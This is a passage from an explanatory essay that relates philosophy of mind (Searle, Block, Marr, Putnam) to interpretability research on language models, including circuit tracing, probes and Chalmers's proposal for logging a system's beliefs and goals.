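This answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, no system within him does. But one computer can simulate another, and the simulated computer may open a file that the host's own programs cannot. Searle considered whether a second subsystem in the man might understand Chinese, and objected that the only evidence for it was the right answers, which is the evidence in dispute. That objection is fair to anyone who relies on the answers alone. But his own evidence that nothing understands Chinese is what the English-speaking man would report, and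 the man might not know about the subsystem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists five other standard replies, including some about robots and simulated brains.

Tracing circuits does not answer Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding what they mean. Given enough time, a person could carry out a network's multiplications by hand, and a diagram of the route through Texas would only describe in more detail the rules that person follows. But a student of logic can derive "q" from "p" and "if p then q" without knowing what "p" and "q" stand for, so someone could accept Searle's argument and still say that a network reasons in this formal sense. Perception is harder to separate from meaning, because seeing a car involves being in a state that is about the car.

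### A machine that looks up every answer

Searle's argument applies to all programs alike, whereas Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. He called this doctrine psychologism. His example is a machine taking the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Programmers have given the machine a list of every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. It finds one that begins with the judge's remark and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass the test, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence because it only looks up text.

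Nobody could build the machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of just 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the argument requires only that the machine is conceivable. We can also imagine a list that covers a human lifetime. This would answer a critic who said that the machine's behaviour distinguishes it from a person because it has nothing to say after an hour.

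Psychologism does not require a machine to work the way people do. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds work differently, as if their designers had made different engineering choices. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. We can therefore judge a system unintelligent because of its internal structure without using human psychology as the standard.

Some findings do distinguish trained networks from a giant lookup table:

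- Replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer to Sacramento. A table indexed by the whole prompt has no intermediate result to replace.
- The same model's feature for adding 6 and 9 works both in sums and in predicting a journal's year. The feature resembles an entry in a small table, but people also memorise single-digit sums, and the model combines this entry with others.
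- The network that learned addition modulo 113 first memorised the answers to its training pairs and later computed them. Its accuracy on those pairs was the same before and after, so only its internal workings could reveal the change.

An accurate probe does not help distinguish a lookup machine from a network that computes its answers, because one could also read the topic of a conversation from the lookup machine's position in its list. The evidence against a giant table is also stronger than the evidence for any particular algorithm, since several algorithms can fit one network. If the heuristics account of arithmetic is right, some networks use something between a table and a general procedure.

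Block also gave reasons to doubt that organisation is enough. He imagined a body controlled by a crowd of tiny people who together reproduce the causal roles of someone's mental states. If this body had no mind, functionalism would be false. A functionalist can insist that it would have one, and intuition about such a strange case is weak evidence either way.

### Marr's three levels

The disagreement is partly about what two systems must have in common before the same word applies to both. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. The table illustrates these levels with the sum 36 + 59.

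| Level | Question | Person with pencil and paper | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What does the system compute, and why? | The sum | The sum |
| Algorithm | What representations and steps does it use? | Adds 6 and 9, carries the 1, adds the tens | Combines an approximate sum with an exact last digit |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | A brain, a hand and paper | Matrix multiplications on computer chips |

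"Adding" names a task, so the person, the model and a pocket calculator all add. If Block is right, whether something is intelligent also depends on its algorithm. Searle thinks understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, which belong to the level of implementation. People may therefore agree on how a network works but disagree about whether it reasons, because they use "reason" to refer to different levels.

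Researchers who compare networks with brains usually claim that the two use similar algorithms, including similar representations. For example, vision networks and the visual cortex both contain edge filters, although computer chips and cells produce them in very different ways. The workspace claim concerns how information is selected and shared. Some units of a language model respond more to sentences than to non-words, as human language areas do, but this is weaker evidence of a similar algorithm because different algorithms could produce the same contrast.

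### Mechanisms within mechanisms

A network has many levels of organisation between the task it performs and the chips it runs on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes these levels using work by Carl Craver and other philosophers of science. On this account, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain some phenomenon. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms, and the lower level is no more real than the higher one. For example, a neuron's firing is one activity in a brain circuit, and it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels.

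This gives another reason to reject the word "only" in the deflationary argument. Biologists explain digestion by enzymes and still say that the stomach digests food. Likewise, if features explain how a model identifies Texas, and weights explain the features, the model still identifies Texas.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. When a larger dictionary splits a feature into narrower ones, the broad and narrow descriptions may both be useful for different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter, counting an explanation as mechanistic only if it concerns the model itself, refers to real entities, follows an unbroken causal chain and could turn out to be false. This excludes correlations, such as explaining ice cream sales by the temperature, and explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. They think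 that a network has internal steps for an explanation to match, but agree that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims.

If two decompositions are equally good and only one contains a step for Texas, it may seem arbitrary to say that the model took that step. Such a claim is safer if it rests on results that any decomposition has to explain, such as the change in the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

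Requiring an explanation to concern the model itself leaves out the rest of the system, which chooses the tokens, feeds written steps back to the model and may use other software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that only systems act. Someone who asks whether Claude reasons may mean the whole system, and tracing a circuit within one forward pass explains only part of it.

### Reading out beliefs and goals

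A person who reasons moves from some beliefs to others, but a list of a system's active concepts does not show what it believes. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could belong to an instruction to kill humans or to a rule against it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes that researchers look for propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that a war has begun, and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

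His long-term goal is "thought logging", a program that would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extended log would also show the system's reasons by recording which attitudes led to which others.

To write such a log, researchers need to know what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a neuron, from its content, which is what it represents. The debate about InceptionV1's cat and car neuron is partly about content, because the neuron's activation carries information about cats, cars and V shapes. Chalmers says most theories of content rely on what a state correlates with (information) or what it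 leads the system to do (use). Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it.

A network trained on the board game Othello meets the conditions of information and use fairly well. Researchers could use probes to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations to represent a black piece as white, the network's moves suited the altered board.

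Current methods are far from producing a thought log. Researchers have to train a probe on examples where they already know the truth, and it detects only the proposition they trained it to detect. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody anticipated, but they mostly don't show how those concepts combine. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained probes that detect names and countries and determine which belong together. These probes can read out that Greg lives in Italy, for example, but only in small artificial worlds. A chain of thought is already written in sentences, but it may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

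Editing experiments show how easily researchers could attribute a belief to a model that doesn't have it. In one, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to go to Rome to see the tower. But when given a prompt that started with Rome and required the name of its tower, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower. The edit may have changed a link between phrases rather than a belief about where the tower is.

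Some object that only minds have beliefs and that AI systems may not have minds. Chalmers replies that researchers can study "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal, though Searle regards talk of what a thermostat perceives as a metaphor. A log of attitudes defined this broadly would not show that a network believes anything in the ordinary sense, which Chalmers treats as a separate question. Grzankowski and colleagues go further and accept everyday attributions of knowledge, belief and desire to language models as a starting point that evidence can overturn, but they urge more caution about consciousness.

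Another objection is that a complete account of the algorithm would predict everything the system does, so we would not need to attribute beliefs and goals to it. Chalmers agrees that such an account would often predict better. But people could not follow it, and it would miss what different systems have in common. Two chess programs with entirely different weights may make the same queen move because both aim to win and judge that the move will achieve it.

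The content of an attitude may also depend on the outside world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water. The people there have the same internal states as we do, but their word "water" refers to that other substance. If he was right, weights and activations alone cannot determine everything that a network's states are about. Chalmers suggests that researchers either work out a system's attitudes from its environment as well as its internal states, or describe their content in terms that do not depend on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here". The second option is easier to apply to a model that has only received text, but it leaves open whether the model's states are about water at all.
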